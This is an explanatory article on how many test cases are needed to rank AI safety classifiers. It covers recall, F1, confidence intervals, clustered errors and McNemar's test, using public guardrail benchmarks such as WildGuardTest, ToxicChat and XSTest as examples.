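# How many test cases it takes to rank safety classifiers

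## Safety classifiers, their scores and the test sets behind them

A safety classifier, often called a guardrail model, is a model that reads a prompt, or a prompt and the response to it, and labels it safe or unsafe. Companies that build products on large language models use these classifiers to block requests for content such as weapons instructions or encouragement of self-harm, and to catch such content when the main model produces it anyway. Buyers and researchers compare classifiers by their scores on public test sets, most of which contain between a hundred and a few thousand prompts, each with a reference label. The leading classifiers' scores often differ by only a point or two. A gap that small can arise because one classifier is better, or by chance, depending on which cases are in the test set.

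*Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, a comparison by the AI testing company Artificial Analysis, describes two places for a classifier in a product. An input guard checks the user's prompt before it reaches the main model. It can stop a jailbreak (a prompt written to get the model to break its rules), and blocking a prompt early also saves the cost of running the main model. An output guard checks the response before it reaches the user, so it can catch a harmful answer to an innocent-looking request. Some products use only one of these guards, and some classifiers can check both prompt and response in a single call.

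Classifying prompts and classifying responses are separate tasks, and they are scored separately. *WildGuard* (Rao, Han and colleagues, 2024) reports that the classifier of the same name, from the Allen Institute for AI, reached an F1 of 88.9% on prompts and 75.4% on responses from the paper's own test set.

### From a score to a verdict

Many classifiers compute a score between 0 and 1 for each category of harm and flag content when a score passes a threshold. OpenAI's *Moderation*, the documentation for the company's free classifier, gives the example of a frame from a war film. The classifier flags the frame for violence, which scores 0.86, but not for graphic violence, which scores 0.38. A lower threshold catches more unsafe content but also flags more safe content. OpenAI advises developers to treat the scores as signals for their own policy and warns that model updates may force them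 to recalibrate.

The choice of threshold can decide a ranking, so a published score applies to a classifier only at the setting used. *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models* (Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali, 2026) reports tests of 14 classifiers on 79,331 prompts. One of them, Alibaba's Qwen Guard, has three verdicts: safe, unsafe and controversial. The paper counts "controversial" as unsafe, and Qwen Guard comes first, catching 83.97% of the unsafe prompts. If "controversial" counts as safe, Qwen Guard catches 46.75% and drops to tenth place, but its precision, the share of flags that are right, rises from 68.79% to 89.12%.

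### Two classifiers on a thousand cases

Suppose two classifiers, A and B, each label a test set of 1,000 cases, 300 unsafe and 700 safe. Each verdict is one of four types. An unsafe case that the classifier flags is a true positive, and one it lets through is a false negative, or miss. A safe case that it flags is a false positive, or false alarm, and one it lets through is a true negative.

| | Classifier A | Classifier B |
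|---|---|---|
| True positives | 255 | 264 |
| False negatives | 45 | 36 |
| False positives | 35 | 38 |
| True negatives | 665 | 662 |
| Recall | 85.0% | 88.0% |
| False-alarm rate | 5.0% | 5.4% |
| Precision | 87.9% | 87.4% |
| Accuracy | 92.0% | 92.6% |
| F1 | 86.4% | 87.7% |

Recall is the share of unsafe cases that the classifier flags, which is 255 out of 300 for A. The miss rate is the share of unsafe cases it doesn't flag, 15% for A. The false-alarm rate is the share of safe cases it flags, 35 out of 700 for A. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are actually unsafe, 255 out of 290 for A.

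Accuracy is the share of verdicts that are right, and it misleads when unsafe cases are rare. A classifier that never flags anything scores 70% on these thousand cases, and would score 93% on a set with 7% unsafe prompts. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), the paper behind OpenAI's first moderation classifier, describes the same problem in an audit of human annotators. Undesired texts were so rare that agreement between annotators and auditors could be high regardless of the quality of the annotations, so the team switched to F1.

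F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. It equals twice the number of true positives, divided by that same figure plus the misses and false alarms. For A, this is 510 divided by 590. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of its two parts, so a classifier needs both good precision and good recall to get a good F1. *ToxicChat* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2023) reports two examples of this effect on chatbot prompts. Perspective API, a toxicity-scoring service first made for online comments, had a precision of 90.9% but a recall of 2.7%. HateBERT, a model for detecting abusive language, had a recall of 77.3% but a precision of 6.3%. Their F1 scores were 5.3% and 11.6%, although an ordinary average of precision and recall would be above 40% for both.

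On a test set of a thousand cases, classifier B caught nine more unsafe cases than classifier A and raised three more false alarms. B's F1 score is therefore 1.3 points higher, and a leaderboard sorted by F1 ranks it above A. Someone about to replace A with B would want to know whether B would still be ahead on another thousand cases.

### The public test sets

Public test sets get their unsafe cases in different ways. Finding them by randomly sampling real traffic takes a lot of labelling. Markov and colleagues found that only 3.4% of random samples from OpenAI's production data carried any undesired label. At that rate, finding 300 unsafe texts means labelling nearly 9,000. They saw self-harm in 0.04% of sampled user prompts, so finding 300 cases of it would mean labelling about 750,000 prompts.

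ToxicChat is nonetheless a sample of this kind, with prompts that real users typed into a public demo of the chatbot Vicuna. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) is at the other extreme, with 250 safe prompts that sound dangerous, such as a question about how to kill weeds, and 200 unsafe counterparts, all written for the test. The researchers labelled each prompt according to what they meant it to be when they wrote it. They designed the set to find chatbots that refuse harmless questions, and classifier developers adopted it later. SimpleSafetyTests has 100 handwritten prompts, all unsafe, on subjects such as child abuse and suicide. *GuardBench* (Bassani and Sanchez, 2024) combines 35 existing sets, including these three, with five new ones.

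| Test set | Total cases | Unsafe cases | Where the labels come from | Source of the counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuardTest (prompts) | 1,699 | 754 | Majority vote of three annotators, then an audit with GPT-4 | Rao and colleagues |
| ToxicChat (test half) | 5,083 | 362 | Four researchers; an automatic filter for low-scoring prompts | Bassani and Sanchez; Rao and colleagues |
| XSTest | 450 | 200 | Construction by the authors | Röttger and colleagues |
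| OpenAI's 2022 moderation set | 1,680 | 522 | Manual labels under OpenAI's own categories | Rao and colleagues |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 100 | 100 | Construction by the authors | Rao and colleagues |
| Aegis (test prompts) | 359 | 233 | Manual labels | Rao and colleagues |
| BeaverTails (330k version, test part) | 11,088 | about 6,100 | Manual labels on prompt-response pairs | Bassani and Sanchez |
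| GuardBench (40 sets) | about 233,000 | about 135,000 | Manual for some sets, construction for others | Sums from Bassani and Sanchez |

GuardBench is effectively smaller than its total number of cases suggests. About 123,000 of the cases are machine translations of English prompts into German, French, Italian and Spanish. Bassani and Sanchez also score each set separately, so no single score is based on the whole collection.

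Test sets with the same name can also contain different cases. GuardBench's version of BeaverTails has 11,088 cases. Rao and colleagues used a subsample of 3,021 to reduce computation, with 1,733 harmful responses, and Harsh and colleagues kept 11,553 cases, all unsafe, from another version.

WildGuardTest appears in many comparisons. To build it, Rao and colleagues had GPT-4 write harmful prompts on 13 kinds of harm, from privacy violations to cyberattacks, and benign prompts that resemble harmful ones or touch on sensitive subjects. They then disguised some prompts from both groups as jailbreaks, using two to seven tricks per prompt collected from real conversations. Several language models, instructed either to comply or to refuse, wrote the responses. The resulting test portion contains 1,725 prompt-response pairs.

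Three crowdworkers judged whether the prompt in each pair was harmful, whether the response was a refusal, and whether the response was harmful. The team used the majority answer as the label and dropped items on which all three workers gave different answers, which was possible because they could answer "unsure". The team then ran GPT-4 over the set and inspected by hand every item where its answer differed from the majority's. Agreement among the workers was 0.55 for harmful prompts, 0.72 for refusals and 0.50 for harmful responses, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

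The paper gives inconsistent counts for the finished set. Its breakdown by kind of harm adds up to 754 harmful and 945 benign prompts, or 1,699 in total, the number Artificial Analysis also found usable. Its separate list of test sets has 810 harmful and 946 benign prompts, or 1,756 in total. That is more than the 1,725 pairs the team started from, so the smaller figures are the credible ones.

### Recall rests on the unsafe cases alone

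Papers advertise the total number of test cases, shown in the second column of the table, but most of those cases can be irrelevant to recall. In the example of A and B, the 700 safe cases don't affect the 85% and the 88%, and adding 10,000 more would not change either figure.

ToxicChat is one of the larger prompt sets, with 5,083 cases in the test half, but only about 7% of them are toxic, so its recall figures are based on just 362 prompts. OpenAI's set is a third of the size but has 522 toxic prompts. The three-point difference in recall between A and B amounts to eleven prompts on ToxicChat, seven on Aegis, six on XSTest and three on SimpleSafetyTests. ToxicChat does measure the false-alarm rate well, because it has about 4,700 safe prompts. SimpleSafetyTests has no safe prompts, so it cannot measure false alarms, and a classifier that flags everything would get a perfect score. The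 same is true of 19 of the 40 sets in GuardBench. The smallest of those 19 has 40 prompts, so a single verdict changes recall by 2.5 points.

Results for a single kind of harm rest on even fewer prompts. WildGuardTest contains 31 harmful prompts about copyright, so each one changes the score on that category by about three percentage points. The test half of ToxicChat has about 90 jailbreaks, and Perspective API caught one of them, a recall of 1.2%. Results on newer sets such as *PolyGuard*, which covers eight domains including finance, law and code generation, can also be read one domain at a time.

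Unlike recall, F1 depends on the mix of safe and unsafe cases in the test set, because a larger share of safe cases leads to more false alarms and lower precision. Classifier A's recall of 85% and false-alarm rate of 5% give an F1 of 86% when 30% of the cases are unsafe. With ToxicChat's mix of safe and unsafe cases, the same rates give an F1 of about 68%.

Rao and colleagues scored classifiers on the 2,853 ToxicChat test prompts that people had labelled. Bassani and Sanchez used all 5,083 test prompts, including those that Lin and colleagues had counted as non-toxic, without human review, because Perspective API gave them a low score. The extra prompts are all nominally safe, so they can add false alarms but no correct detections. Four classifiers appear in both papers, and each has an F1 score 5 to 12 points lower on the full set. On OpenAI's set, where both papers used the same 1,680 prompts,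 the scores of these four classifiers differ by less than two points between the papers, so differences in how the two teams ran the models probably don't explain much of the drop on ToxicChat.

### A sample and the cases it stands for

All of these scores describe a finite list of cases. A company choosing a classifier cares about a larger group, such as all the unsafe prompts its users might send. The test set represents that group in the way a poll represents an electorate. Classifier A catches some unsafe prompts and misses others, and a set of 300 may by chance contain slightly more or fewer of the ones it misses than their true share. If A would catch 86% of all such prompts, it might catch 255 in one set of 300, 262 in the next and 258 in a third, with no change to the classifier.

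Lin and colleagues built ToxicChat from a random portion of the prompts sent to the Vicuna demo between 30 March and 12 April 2023. After cleaning and labelling, they had 10,166 prompts, which they split at random into a training half and a test half. A different split would have put different toxic prompts in the test half and slightly changed every classifier's recall. XSTest involved no random split, but its 25 handwritten safe prompts for each of ten types could also have been different. It is also harder to say which larger group of prompts a handwritten set represents.

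Only new cases, with new labels, would reveal this kind of error. Rerunning a classifier on the same cases with fixed settings will usually produce the same verdicts and therefore the same score. Larger sets reduce the error because lucky and unlucky draws tend to cancel out, though for recall only additional unsafe cases help. B leads in recall by nine prompts out of 300. A different 300 might have included enough prompts that A catches and B misses for A to rank first.

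## How uncertain a single score is

The standard error of a score is the typical size of its variation from one test set to another drawn in the same way.

To derive it, score each unsafe case 1 if the classifier flags it and 0 if it doesn't, and let p be the true recall, meaning the share of all similar unsafe cases that the classifier would flag. A randomly drawn case scores 1 with probability p, at a distance of 1 − p from the average, and 0 with probability 1 − p, at a distance of p. The variance, or average squared distance, is p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p², which simplifies to p(1 − p). Variances of independent draws add up, so the number of flagged cases out of n has a variance of np(1 − p). Recall is that number divided by n, and dividing a quantity by n divides its variance by n². The result is p(1 − p)/n, and the standard error is its square root:

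standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n)

With p at 86% and n at 300, the standard error is 2.0 points, or six prompts. About two thirds of such test sets would give a count between 252 and 264.

Because n is under a square root, halving the error takes four times as many cases. The 2.0-point error falls to 1.0 with 1,200 unsafe cases and to 0.5 with 4,800. The error also depends on the score, because p(1 − p) is largest when p is 50% and shrinks as p approaches 0% or 100%.

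### Three intervals for a proportion

Nobody knows the true p, so the simplest method replaces it with the observed share, p̂. In large samples the observed share is roughly normally distributed, which puts it within 1.96 standard errors of the true value 95% of the time. This gives the Wald interval:

p̂ ± 1.96 × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n)

Classifier A from the running example caught 255 of 300 unsafe cases, a recall of 85%. Its standard error is 2.06 points, so the 95% interval runs from 81.0% to 89.0%. The 95% means that if many teams each drew 300 cases and computed an interval this way, about 95% of their intervals would contain A's true recall.

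The Wald interval is unreliable for scores near 0% or 100%. If a classifier flags all 100 prompts in SimpleSafetyTests, its estimated standard error is zero and its interval runs from 100% to 100%. If it misses one, two or three prompts, the upper end of the interval is above 100%. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) shows both faults in actual results on a tool-use test with 20 questions.

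The interval can also fail less visibly. In *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001) calculated how often it contains the true value. With 100 cases, it does so 95.2% of the time when the true rate is 10.6%, but only 91.1% of the time when the true rate is 10.7%. This drop occurs because counts are whole numbers. For example, a classifier that misses six of 100 cases gets an interval for its miss rate that ends at 10.65%. That interval includes 10.6% but not 10.7%, and a classifier with a true miss rate of 10.7% makes exactly six misses about 4% of the time.

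The Wilson interval avoids estimating the standard error from the observed share. It contains every value of p for which p̂ lies within 1.96 standard errors, with the standard error computed from that p. Finding the two end points means solving a quadratic equation, and with z = 1.96 the solution is:

(p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

For A, this gives 80.5% to 88.6%. If true recall were 80.5%, the standard error would be 2.29 points, and the observed 85% would be 1.96 standard errors above it. At 88.6% the standard error would be 1.83 points, so the upper end is closer to 85% than the lower end is. Agresti and Coull (1998), in *Approximate is Better than "Exact" for Interval Estimation of Binomial Proportions*, explain the interval's midpoint as a weighted average of the observed share and one half. At the 95% level, the midpoint is almost the same as the share after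 adding two successes and two failures to the data.

The Clopper-Pearson interval uses exact binomial probabilities instead of the normal distribution. Its lower end is the recall at which A would catch 255 or more cases only 2.5% of the time, and its upper end is the recall at which A would catch 255 or fewer only 2.5% of the time. For x successes in n cases, the end points are quantiles of the beta distribution, which most statistics software can compute:

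lower end = the 2.5% quantile of Beta(x, n − x + 1)

upper end = the 97.5% quantile of Beta(x + 1, n − x)

This interval contains the true value at least 95% of the time, whatever that value is. Whole-number counts rarely allow exactly 95%, and the method always errs toward higher coverage, which makes the interval wider. Brown and colleagues call it "wastefully conservative".

| Interval | 255 of 300 | 98 of 100 |
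|---|---|---|
| Wald | 81.0% to 89.0% | 95.3% to 100.7% |
| Wilson | 80.5% to 88.6% | 93.0% to 99.4% |
| Clopper-Pearson | 80.4% to 88.8% | 93.0% to 99.8% |

For A's recall, the choice of method moves the endpoints by little more than half a percentage point. The choice matters more for small test sets and for scores near 0% or 100%. Brown and colleagues prefer Wilson's method to the other two, as do Agresti and Coull.

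Classifier B caught 264 of the same 300 cases, or 88%, with a Wilson interval of 83.8% to 91.2%. Each classifier's observed rate (85% for A, 88% for B) lies inside the other's interval. The intervals for the false-alarm rates are narrower, at 3.6% to 6.9% for A and 4.0% to 7.4% for B, because those rates are close to zero and are based on 700 safe cases.

### Margins at common test-set sizes

The table gives 1.96 standard errors, in percentage points, for test sets of different sizes.

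| Cases behind the score | Score of 80% | Score of 90% | Score of 98% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | ±7.8 | ±5.9 | ±2.7 |
| 450 | ±3.7 | ±2.8 | ±1.3 |
| 1,700 | ±1.9 | ±1.4 | ±0.7 |
| 5,000 | ±1.1 | ±0.8 | ±0.4 |
| 30,000 | ±0.5 | ±0.3 | ±0.2 |

The ±2.7 in the first row is only a rough guide, because the Wilson interval for 98 out of 100 extends 5.0 points below the score and 1.4 points above it.

XSTest has 450 prompts and WildGuardTest about 1,700, so the second and third rows apply to accuracy on those sets. A recall of 80% on ToxicChat's 362 toxic prompts has a margin of 4.1 points. Using every prompt in the test half would give a margin of 1.1 points, which is too small because recall is measured only on the toxic prompts. Measuring a recall of 85% to within one point takes about 4,900 unsafe cases. If 7% of prompts are toxic, as in ToxicChat, finding that many would require labeling about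 69,000 prompts.

### F1 needs its own formula

None of these intervals applies directly to F1, because F1 is not a share of a fixed number of cases. Its formula is 2TP/(2TP + FP + FN), where TP, FP and FN are the numbers of true positives, false positives and false negatives. True positives count twice, and the denominator depends on how many safe cases the classifier flags.

However, F1 is a simple function of a proportion. *Confidence Intervals for the F1 Score* (Lam, Gopal and Qian, 2023) starts from F*, the number of true positives divided by TP + FP + FN. The denominator, v, is the number of cases that are unsafe, flagged or both. Given v, F* behaves like any other proportion, and F1 = 2F*/(1 + F*).

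The delta method turns the standard error of F* into one for F1. Over a short range a smooth curve is nearly straight, so a small error in F* becomes an error in F1 of the same size times the slope of the curve. Here the slope is 2/(1 + F*)². Classifier A has 255 true positives, 35 false positives and 45 false negatives, so v is 335 and F* is 76.1%. The standard error of F* is 2.33 points and the slope is 0.645, which gives F1 a standard error of 1.50 points. In terms of F1 alone, the formula is:

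standard error of F1 = √(F1(1 − F1)(2 − F1)²/2v)

A's F1 of 86.4% therefore has an interval of 83.5% to 89.4%, and B's 87.7% has one of 84.9% to 90.5%. Alternatively, we can compute the Wilson interval for F* and convert both ends to F1, which gives 83.2% to 89.1% for A. This interval cannot extend above 100% or shrink to zero width.

Correctly passed safe cases do not count towards v, so a large test set can still give an uncertain F1. In one example from Lam and colleagues, a language model had to find suggestions in 833 posts from a software forum. It had 77 true positives, 44 false positives and 10 false negatives, so v was only 131. Its F1 was 74.0%, with a converted Wilson interval of 66.9% to 80.1%.

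Hsu, Liu and Shyr (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Statistical Inference and Power Analysis*, treat the numbers of unsafe and safe cases as fixed and let only the classifier's hits and false alarms vary. This suits a test set built with a chosen mix of the two. For A, it reduces the standard error only slightly, from 1.50 to 1.46 points. They also note that most studies rank classifiers on F1 without formal inference.

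The bootstrap produces an interval without a formula. A program draws 1,000 cases at random from the 1,000 in the test set, putting each case back after drawing it, so some cases appear several times and about 37% never appear. It computes F1 on the new set and repeats this perhaps 10,000 times. The interval is the middle 95% of the resulting scores. The bootstrap works for almost any score, but it requires the verdict on every case, while the delta method requires only three counts. Bootstrap intervals can also be too narrow on small test sets.

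### F1 and the share of unsafe cases

These intervals assume that future cases have the same mix of safe and unsafe as the test set. With recall r, false-alarm rate f and base rate b (the share of cases that are unsafe), a formula from *Prevalence Threshold and bounds in the Accuracy of Binary Classification Systems* (2021) can be written as:

F1 = 2rb/(rb + f(1 − b) + b)

A change in b can reverse a ranking as well as lower every score. *On Model Evaluation under Non-constant Class Imbalance* (2020) shows this with two classifiers and warns that a researcher could pick the mix that favours their own. The ranking of A and B can also reverse. B leads by 1.3 points on the test set, where 30% of cases are unsafe. B has higher recall but raises more false alarms, which lower its F1 more as safe cases become more common. The two are level when one case in 15 is unsafe. At the 3.4% that Markov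 and colleagues found in OpenAI's traffic, A would lead with an F1 of 52.0% against 51.4%, although neither classifier's recall or false-alarm rate has changed. A confidence interval computed on the original thousand cases does not account for this shift.

### Averages over several test sets

Papers often summarise a classifier by its average F1 over several test sets. If the sets share no cases, the errors in the scores are independent, and the variance of the average of three scores is the sum of their variances divided by nine. *Confidence interval for micro-averaged F1 and macro-averaged F1 scores* (Takahashi, Yamamoto and colleagues, 2021) derives the formula for the average F1 over several classes within one test set. That formula also includes covariance terms, because the same cases affect several of the scores.

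Suppose A had its recall of 85% and false-alarm rate of 5% on each of three public sets:

| Test set | Cases | v | F1 | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 450 | about 213 | 88.9% | 1.7 points |
| OpenAI's 2022 moderation set | 1,680 | about 580 | 86.7% | 1.1 points |
| ToxicChat (test half) | 5,083 | about 598 | 67.9% | 1.8 points |
| Average | | | 81.2% | 0.9 points |

The standard error of the average is √(1.69² + 1.13² + 1.78²)/3, or 0.90 points, which gives an interval of 79.4% to 82.9%. ToxicChat is the largest set but has the largest error, because its v is barely higher than that of OpenAI's set and an F1 of 68% is inherently less certain than one of 87%.

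The average has a margin of 1.8 points. A common shortcut, treating the average as a proportion of all 7,213 cases, understates the margin as 0.9 points. XSTest has 6% of the cases but a third of the weight, and contributes 39% of the variance of the average. Making OpenAI's set ten times larger would reduce the margin only to 1.6 points, so the money would be better spent on more XSTest-style prompts or more toxic chat prompts.

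### Cases that resemble each other

The standard error formula assumes independent draws, but test sets often contain many cases written from one template, such as the same question with different verbs and objects. If a classifier wrongly flags one question about how to kill a process on a computer, it will probably flag others like it. Each additional case from that template therefore adds less information than a case on a new subject.

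The correlation between two cases from the same template, written ρ (rho), measures this resemblance. It is 0 if a mistake on one case has no bearing on the next, and 1 if the classifier gets each template entirely right or entirely wrong. With m cases per template, each case is correlated with m − 1 others, which multiplies the variance of the average by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. The same amount of information would come from a smaller number of independent cases, the effective sample size:

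effective sample size = n/(1 + (m − 1)ρ)

With 25 cases per template and a ρ of 0.1, the divisor is 3.4, so the effective sample size is about 29% of n. XSTest's safe prompts come in ten types of 25. If ρ were 0.1 within each type, the 250 prompts would carry as much information as 74 independent ones, and a false-alarm rate of 10% would have a margin of 6.9 points instead of 3.7. Even a ρ of 0.01 would reduce the effective sample size by about a fifth.

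Adding prompts to existing templates soon stops helping, and new templates would be far more useful. Ten templates with a ρ of 0.1 can never give more information than 100 independent cases, however many prompts each template has. Going from 25 to 1,000 prompts per template would raise the total from 250 to 10,000, but the effective sample size only from 74 to 99.

In practice ρ is unknown and clusters (groups of related cases) differ in size. Clustered standard errors, a technique from the social sciences, estimate the effect of clustering from the results. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024), a paper from Anthropic, sets out their use for language model evaluations. For every pair of cases in the same cluster, the calculation multiplies the two scores' deviations from the average score. The product is positive if the scores are on the same side of the average and negative if they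 are on opposite sides. The sum of these products, counting each pair twice, is divided by n² and added to the ordinary squared standard error.

Miller applied the method to Anthropic models on three tests. On DROP, which has many questions about each passage of text, the standard error tripled from 0.44 to 1.34 points. On RACE-H, another reading test with fewer questions per passage, it rose only from 0.46 to 0.51. On MGSM, which has 250 mathematics questions, each in ten languages, it rose from 0.86 to 1.62. For MGSM, the formula for equal clusters gives a ρ of about 0.28 and an effective sample size of about 700 out of 2,500. GuardBench's machine translations may have a similar effect, since they repeat English prompts in four other languages.

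The Python library *evalci* (2026) computes clustered intervals from a table of results for each case. The table also has to record which cases belong to the same cluster, information that a published score alone doesn't contain. The intervals become unreliable when there are few clusters, as with XSTest's ten types.

### Which cases the interval describes

Miller treats the questions in a test as a random draw from a much larger, unseen collection of questions, so the intervals above describe the classifier's score on that larger collection. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST AI 800-3), distinguishes two possible targets. Benchmark accuracy is performance on the fixed set of test items, and generalized accuracy is performance on all potential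 items similar to them.

The report's examples come from 22 large language models on three question-answering tests. Such models can answer the same question differently from one run to the next, so even benchmark accuracy is uncertain until evaluators have run each question many times. The selection of questions adds further uncertainty to generalized accuracy. NIST's *New Report*, the announcement of the publication, shows that, as a result, some pairs of models differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, a test of difficult science questions. The usual standard error, computed from the spread of scores across questions, is valid for generalized accuracy but makes the interval for benchmark accuracy too wide.

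If a safety classifier always returns the same verdict on the same text, its accuracy on the benchmark's own cases has no uncertainty. In the running example, A's recall on the 300 unsafe cases is exactly 85% and B's is exactly 88%, so B is better on those cases. The intervals, 80.5% to 88.6% for A and 83.8% to 91.2% for B, are for recall on similar, unseen cases.

Some classifiers sample their verdicts at random, as chatbots do, so they may give a different answer when run again on the same case. Averaging repeated runs reduces this part of the uncertainty but not the part that comes from which cases were selected. In one of Miller's examples, the chance of a right answer is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions. Two runs per question then reduce the variance by a third, four reduce it by half, and no number of runs can reduce it by more than two thirds.

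The NIST report also proposes a statistical model that can give narrower intervals for generalized accuracy from the same data. It jointly estimates the difficulty of each question and the ability of each language model. The narrower intervals depend on extra assumptions about how difficulty varies, which evaluators can partly check against the results.

The choice of target also determines how to treat templates. If XSTest's ten types are a sample of the many ways a safe prompt can sound dangerous, the types are clusters and the wider interval is the right one. If a developer cares only about those ten types, a new test set would contain the same types with different prompts, so differences between the types add no uncertainty and the interval can be slightly narrower than the ordinary one. Both intervals can be computed from the same 250 verdicts, so a margin of error is incomplete without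 a statement of the cases it covers.

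## Testing whether two classifiers differ on the same cases

The 95% intervals for A's and B's recall overlap widely. Overlapping intervals don't settle whether two classifiers can be told apart, even when the scores come from separate test sets.

Suppose two such scores each have a standard error of 2 points. Each interval then extends 3.9 points either side of its score, so the intervals overlap until the scores are 7.8 points apart. The variance of the difference between two independent scores is the sum of their variances, so the difference has a standard error of √(2² + 2²), or 2.8 points. The difference is statistically significant at the 5% level if it is more than 1.96 of these standard errors, or 5.5 points. Two equally good classifiers would show a gap that large less than 5% of the time. Any gap between 5.5 and 7.8 points is therefore significant even though the intervals overlap.

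A and B also labelled the same cases, which makes the comparison even more precise. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compares this to exams. If one candidate scores 50% on this year's exam and another scores 60% on last year's, last year's exam may have been easier. Giving both candidates the same exam rules out that explanation.

The two recall figures don't show which cases each classifier missed. Suppose the case-by-case results on the 300 unsafe cases were:

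| | B catches | B misses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A catches | 243 | 12 | 255 |
| A misses | 21 | 24 | 45 |
| Total | 264 | 36 | 300 |

A disagreement is a test case that one classifier gets right and the other gets wrong. Of the 33 disagreements here, B is right on 21 and A on 12. B's lead of nine cases comes from these 33, because the classifiers are either both right or both wrong on each of the other 267.

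### The variance of a paired difference

For each case, let d be 1 if only B is right, −1 if only A is right, and 0 otherwise. The average of d is B's lead in recall, (21 − 12)/300, or 3.0 points. Now let D be the probability of a disagreement and δ (delta) the true difference in recall. The square of d is 1 for every disagreement and 0 for every other case, so its average is D. A variance equals the average square minus the square of the average, which here is D − δ². Dividing by the number of cases and taking the square root gives:

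standard error of the difference = √((D − δ²)/n)

With D at 11% and δ at 3%, the standard error is 1.91 points and the 95% interval for B's lead runs from −0.7 to 6.7 points. Treating the two recalls as independent would give a standard error of 2.79 points and an interval of −2.5 to 8.5.

The paired interval is narrower because the classifiers share many of their errors. A test set with unusually many hard cases lowers both scores, so much of the effect cancels out in the difference. The variance of a difference is the sum of the two variances minus twice the covariance. The covariance here is the share of cases that both classifiers catch minus the product of their recalls, 0.81 − 0.85 × 0.88, or 0.062. If their errors were unrelated, the covariance would be zero, and A and B would both miss only about five cases, instead of the 24 they do miss, and disagree on about 70.

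Wang measured the effect of pairing on more than 100,000 pairs of language models. The variance of the paired difference was usually close to p(1 − p), the variance of a single model's result on one question. That is about half of what it would be if the two models' results were independent. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, a gap between two models scoring near 50% is significant at about 11 points if the analysis ignores the pairing and at about 8 if it uses it. A and B fit the pattern, with a paired variance of 0.109 compared with 0.128 for A alone and 0.106 for B alone. Wang's data come from tests that score whether answers are correct, in areas such as mathematics and coding, so the rule is only a first guess for safety classifiers.

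Pairing can also widen an interval if the two classifiers fail on different kinds of case. In *Approximate Statistical Tests for Comparing Supervised Classification Learning Algorithms*, Dietterich (1998) simulated two learning algorithms with equal overall error rates, each weak on a different half of the cases. Samples with too many cases from one half favoured the algorithm that did better on that half, so the test for independent proportions reported false differences too often. On real data, the test rarely reported false differences but had low power. Dietterich saw no justification for using it uncorrected on a shared test set.

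### McNemar's test

The standard alternative is McNemar's test, which comes from psychology. *Note on the sampling error of the difference between correlated proportions* (McNemar, 1947) gave formulas for judging the difference between two proportions measured on the same subjects. Half a century later, Dietterich compared five tests for comparing learning algorithms and found that only McNemar's had an acceptable rate of falsely finding a difference when an algorithm can be run only once.

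The test uses only the disagreements. Let b be the number of cases that only B gets right and c the number that only A gets right. If the two classifiers are equally good, each disagreement is as likely to favour one as the other, like the toss of a fair coin. Each toss adds 1 to b − c or subtracts 1 from it, and so contributes a variance of 1. The difference b − c therefore has an average of zero and a variance of b + c, and dividing it by its standard error gives:

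z = (b − c)/√(b + c)

The square of z, (b − c)²/(b + c), approximately follows the chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom, so the result is significant at the 5% level if the square exceeds 3.84. For A and B, the square is 81/33, or 2.45, which gives a p-value of 0.117. The p-value is the probability of a split at least as uneven as this one if the classifiers were equally good.

The exact form of the test replaces the approximation with coin-toss probabilities. A fair coin tossed 33 times has an 8.1% chance of landing heads 12 times or fewer. The split could have been just as uneven in A's favour, so the test doubles this figure, giving a p-value of 0.163.

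Because the counts are whole numbers, the exact test is too cautious, like the Clopper-Pearson interval. The mid-p version includes only half the probability of the observed result. The probability of exactly 12 heads is 4.1%, so the one-sided figure falls from 8.1% to 6.1% and the doubled p-value to 0.121. A fourth version, the continuity correction, subtracts 1 from the absolute difference between b and c before squaring, to approximate the exact test.

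| Version of the test | p-value for a split of 21 to 12 | p-value for a split of 10 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Chi-squared | 0.117 | 0.007 |
| Chi-squared with continuity correction | 0.164 | 0.016 |
| Exact | 0.163 | 0.012 |
| Mid-p | 0.121 | 0.006 |

The last column shows what would happen if A and B kept the same recalls but disagreed on only 11 cases. B would still have a net gain of nine cases, catching 10 that A misses and missing one that A catches. A split that uneven would be unlikely if each disagreement were equally likely to favor either classifier, so every version of the test now finds a significant difference. The separate intervals for A and B would not change.

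The test needs the number of cases on which the two classifiers disagree, so someone who has only the two published scores can't run it. Suppose the recalls are 85% and 88% on 300 cases. At one extreme, the second classifier alone catches 9 cases and the first alone catches none, which gives an exact p-value of 0.004. At the other, the second alone catches 45 and the first alone catches 36, which gives a p-value of about 0.37.

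Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, calculated how often each version reports a difference between equal proportions. They covered 9,595 scenarios with 10 to 100 pairs and a nominal rate of 5%. The exact test's rate averaged 2.0%. The mid-p test averaged 3.5% and never exceeded 5%. The plain chi-squared test averaged 4.3% and exceeded 5% in 29% of scenarios, though never by more than 0.4 percentage points. They recommend the mid-p test, or the plain chi-squared test if these small excesses are acceptable, and advise against the other two versions in all situations. In one of their examples, from a trial with 161 cancer patients, the choice of test determines whether a split of 16 to 6 is significant at the 5% level, because the p-value is 0.053 with the exact test and 0.035 with mid-p.

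McNemar's test compares two finished classifiers. A developer who wants to know whether one training method is better than another also has to account for variation between training runs, which a single pair can't show.

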